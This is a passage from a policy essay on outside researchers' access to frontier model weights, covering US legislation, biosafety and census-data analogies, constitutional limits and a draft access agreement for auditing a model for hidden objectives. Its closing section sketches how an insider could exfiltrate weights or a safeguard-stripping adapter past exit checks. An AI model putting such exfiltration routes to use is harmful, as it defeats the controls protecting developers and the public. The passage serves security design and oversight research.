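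In September, 28 organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source laboratories have the same worry, because customers might prefer models that look government-approved.

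Some critics think the program is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that two weeks after Commerce shut off Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It argues that, with secret criteria, an administration could give one political party's committee early access and refuse the other's. The center regularly opposes this president, and its example is hypothetical. But Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

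Some secrecy is reasonable because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this for technical details, but replies that export control has long published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while classifying the government's assessment methods. In this respect, ordinary export control is a better template than the new framework. De Mooy also wants a maximum review period with release by default when it ends, published criteria for choosing partners, written reasons with an appeal, and yearly statistics. These would be equally useful to researchers asking for access.

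Despite the pressure, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Two Democratic senators wrote to ask about the industry's influence on it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

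### What three proposals in Congress offer researchers

The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along of three proposals to regulate frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before a House committee. Under the July version, a new under secretary of commerce would license outside organizations to verify developers' safety practices. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

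That version has two useful ideas for an access program. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, unauthorized access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is harmed, and GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies. The bill also poses a risk to hosted research, because Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending a model even inside the company that made it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Such an order would presumably stop outside researchers working there too.

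Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The main provisions of these proposals don't appear to give academics any right of access for their own research. The evaluators they describe work for the government or check a company's compliance. A university group could perhaps apply to become a licensed verifier, but that job is different from the research it proposed. A regulator might later add a right of access by rule, but the group would have to persuade the regulator to do so.

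### How the government controls dangerous pathogens

Export control mostly concerns transfers. The EAR don't require everyone who holds a controlled item to register it, and BIS doesn't count items lost inside the country. The Federal Select Agent Program requires registration and counts losses for roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the program. A laboratory must register before it possesses a listed agent, even if it will never ship one, and the registration lasts at most three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, including US citizens, and the check usually takes weeks. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a written account within seven days.

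The program excludes citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Nationality would therefore not bar any of the eight researchers from handling anthrax. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also judge each person's reliability before granting access and keep reviewing it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax, had mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The government added the reliability requirement after that finding.

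About 230 organizations were registered in the early 2020s. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), who worked on the program at the CDC, counted 727 reports from 2004 to 2010, 88 of possible losses and 639 of possible releases. Investigators confirmed no thefts and only one loss, a package that disappeared in shipping. Eleven laboratory workers became infected, and none died.

The absence of confirmed thefts is a better record than anyone could claim for universities' compliance with deemed export rules, because nobody has counted the violations there. But someone can take a few bacterial cells and grow more while leaving every vial in place, so an inventory can miss a theft, just as a count of weight files can miss a copy.

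The program's largest known failure occurred at an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. GAO reported in 2018 that the laboratory made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors from 2004 to 2015. The staff believed they had killed the bacteria. A custodian of weights could make a similar mistake by approving the release of a file of activations that still contained enough information to rebuild part of the model, so it should test its checks on outgoing files as well as its access controls.

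These controls are expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and found that federal funding per published paper had risen two- to fivefold. Some of that increase may reflect the surge in funding after the 2001 attacks rather than the rules. GAO found in 2017 that the program was also not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw, because the two agencies in charge ran them.

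### Research inside the government's data centers

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are a closer match for hosted access. They let outsiders work with confidential records, such as individual companies' answers to Census Bureau surveys. The records never leave the government's servers. The bureau opened the first center in Boston in 1994. There are now more than 30, mostly at universities, and hundreds of researchers use them.

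A researcher works in a secure room at a terminal with no internet connection and no way to save files to a drive. Staff check every table or estimate before it leaves to make sure nobody could use it to identify a person or business. Researchers swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and breaking it can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Noncitizens can qualify if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years, so the Chinese doctoral student, who has lived there for ten, would meet the residence rule.

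The main drawbacks for researchers are delay and less freedom to choose a question. Researchers often used to wait six months or more for approval. Federal policy now sets a target of 12 weeks when one agency owns the data and allows longer when several do. Projects that use the Census Bureau's own confidential data must benefit the bureau's programs, which rules out some good research. A similar condition would be a poor one for an audit whose result could embarrass an AI developer, though the developer might like it.

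There seem to be no publicly known thefts of a whole data file through a center, although the centers don't appear to publish regular counts of incidents. The harder problem is that outputs that are harmless individually can reveal confidential data when combined. Census Bureau researchers combined tables already published from the 2010 census and rebuilt individual records that exactly matched the confidential ones for 46% of the population. With commercial data, they could confirm the identities of 17%. The data centers' outputs differ from those tables, but the same kind of arithmetic could recover one token's activations from two averages. Statisticians have also had decades to work out rules for safe tables, and no one has comparable rules for activations.

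The statistical agencies' application process is also worth copying. A 2018 law requires the agencies to use a common application with set criteria, deadlines, an appeals process and public reporting. The law already gives economists most of what De Mooy wants.

### Constitutional limits

A law that licensed access to weights could conflict with the First Amendment, depending largely on whether weights count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also distinguishes weights from source code, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine.

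An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be treated as speech, so restrictions would face the most demanding constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are hard to understand as communication from one human to another, though it accepts that some laws on AI systems or weights could be unconstitutional.

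The nearest precedent is the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's challenge, in the 1990s, to an export control rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. A district court held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, but did not extend this to object code. The panel also objected that the licensing rules, by then part of the EAR, had no firm time limit and no court review. The panel's decision was later withdrawn, so it is not binding, but a lack of court review would still be a problem for any license that restricted speech.

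To apply the deemed export rule to weights, the government would also have to call them technology, which the EAR define as information, but it would want to call them machine instructions to defeat a First Amendment challenge. Both descriptions can be accurate, since plenty of information has little constitutional protection, but a judge would probably ask about the difference.

Restrictions on research are much harder to defend than restrictions on a file. Some people have proposed classifying dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher raise this problem even though they favor strong controls on dangerous AI.

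Mark and Scher think courts would be more tolerant of a licensing system for releasing models. The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The government may hold something back only for a short, fixed period, a court must decide promptly, and the government has to prove its case. They add that Congress would have to authorize the system clearly. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly sees only limited room for federal rules on open-weight models.

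In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) sensibly concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. For research access, that means setting clear standards and deadlines, providing court review, and restricting access to the weights but not publication of the research. A developer and a university can agree to wait 30 days before publication, but the same wait would be much easier to challenge if the government imposed it.

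### A draft for the invented group

The developer and the university could sign the following terms now. Congress could later make the terms about the government binding by passing a short law that recognizes such agreements.

1. **Purpose.** The group may search one named version of the model for hidden objectives and test its methods on altered copies. It may not use the model for anything else. The developer will preserve that version for two years after the group publishes.

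2. **People.** Only named people may log in. The custodian will vet each of them, and every administrator of the hosting machines, by their ties, finances and conduct, whatever their citizenship. It will decide within 30 days and give written reasons. Anyone it refuses may appeal to the panel described in clause 6. It will check people again before they begin fine-tuning and whenever they change jobs.

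3. **Place.** The weights and all altered copies will stay on the developer's premises. Researchers will work there or log in from one secure room at the university.

4. **Form of access.** Researchers may record activations, run their own tools and, if cleared for it, fine-tune the model. They may not read or copy the weight file. At most 10 gigabytes a day and 50 gigabytes in total may leave, and a second person must approve every file. The developer will answer requests for new operations within five working days.

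5. **Logging.** The system will record every login, experiment and outgoing file in a log that neither the researchers nor the people who approve files can edit. Security staff will review it every day. They may not tell the developer's managers what the group is testing or finding.

6. **Publication.** The developer has 30 days to object to a draft. A panel of a security specialist, an independent AI researcher and a lawyer, chosen before the project starts, will settle objections within 10 days. It may remove only secrets that the developer supplied. It may hold back a security vulnerability until day 90, or a recipe for removing safeguards for as long as stolen copies would be dangerous. If the panel misses its deadline, the group may publish. The group may always report what it asked for and what the developer refused.

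7. **Incident reports.** Anyone who suspects that weights have leaked must tell the security officer at once. The custodian must tell the inspector within 24 hours and send a written report within seven days. Nobody will lose access for promptly reporting their own honest mistake.

8. **Inspection.** An inspector with no other business with either side may visit unannounced. Before the project starts and once during it, the inspector will try to steal a dummy file and to get a disguised piece of it past the exit check. The inspector will publish yearly counts of applications, refusals, delays and incidents.

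9. **Penalties.** Someone who knowingly copies weights will lose access permanently and owe damages. A developer that blocks a paper outside clause 6 will repay the cost of the project. The panel will decide disputes about either, and both sides may go to court.

10. **Expiry and suspension.** Access ends after six months. The developer may end it sooner only for a security breach that the panel confirms. The government may suspend access only by a written order that states the risk and the people or operations it covers, and the order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. During a suspension, the custodian will preserve the group's files, and the end date will move back by the same number of days.

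Clauses 3 and 4 follow the rules for data centers, while clauses 7 and 8 mostly follow those of the pathogen program. Using an outside inspector avoids the conflict that GAO found in the pathogen program. Under the graded vetting proposed earlier, six of the eight researchers would get hosted access. The other two, who still receive payments from Chinese universities, would work on open-weight models.

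### Three attempts to break it

Suppose the engineer with unexplained debts decides to sell the model. The engineer can run experiments but can't open the weight file, and would have to smuggle pieces out as research data. Even if nobody noticed, the engineer could get only a tenth of the weights out under the 50-gigabyte limit, after compressing them to half a byte each. A small imitation of the model or an adapter that strips its safeguards would fit under the limit, so the custodian depends on the second approver to stop those.

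A thief on the developer's own staff is more dangerous. The draft covers the administrators of the machines the group uses, but the developer probably keeps other copies of the weights for its own work. It could follow all ten clauses and still have the weights stolen from another server. That weakness would exist without the eight researchers, but people might well blame them for the theft.

Suppose the group finds a hidden objective a month before the developer plans to sell shares to the public, and the developer marks the whole paper confidential. By day 40, either the panel will have rejected the objection or its deadline will have passed, and the group can publish. The developer can't end the project in retaliation without showing the panel a breach. It could still be slow and unhelpful about new operations, which the group could report but not prevent, and it could decline to host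 another academic project. A law could require developers to accept qualified groups, but they would fight it as a forced disclosure of trade secrets, so the draft lets them decide whether to accept a group in the first place.

The draft gives the least protection against an overnight order. A contract between two private parties doesn't bind the Commerce Department, and a developer that received another letter like the one in June would obey it. The British and Indian researchers and the Chinese doctoral student would have to stop that night, leaving three of the six at work.

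Even as a statute, clause 10 would have shortened Fable 5's June shutdown only from 18 days to 14. Its other terms would help more. If an order had to state the risk, the government could hardly justify stopping a monitored audit on the grounds that strangers had found a way around the public model's safeguards. If the government had evidence against the hosting site, it could present it to a judge and keep access closed. Meanwhile, the group would keep its files and the findings it had already taken out. An 18-day stop would use up about a tenth of its six months, and the group would get those days back at the end.
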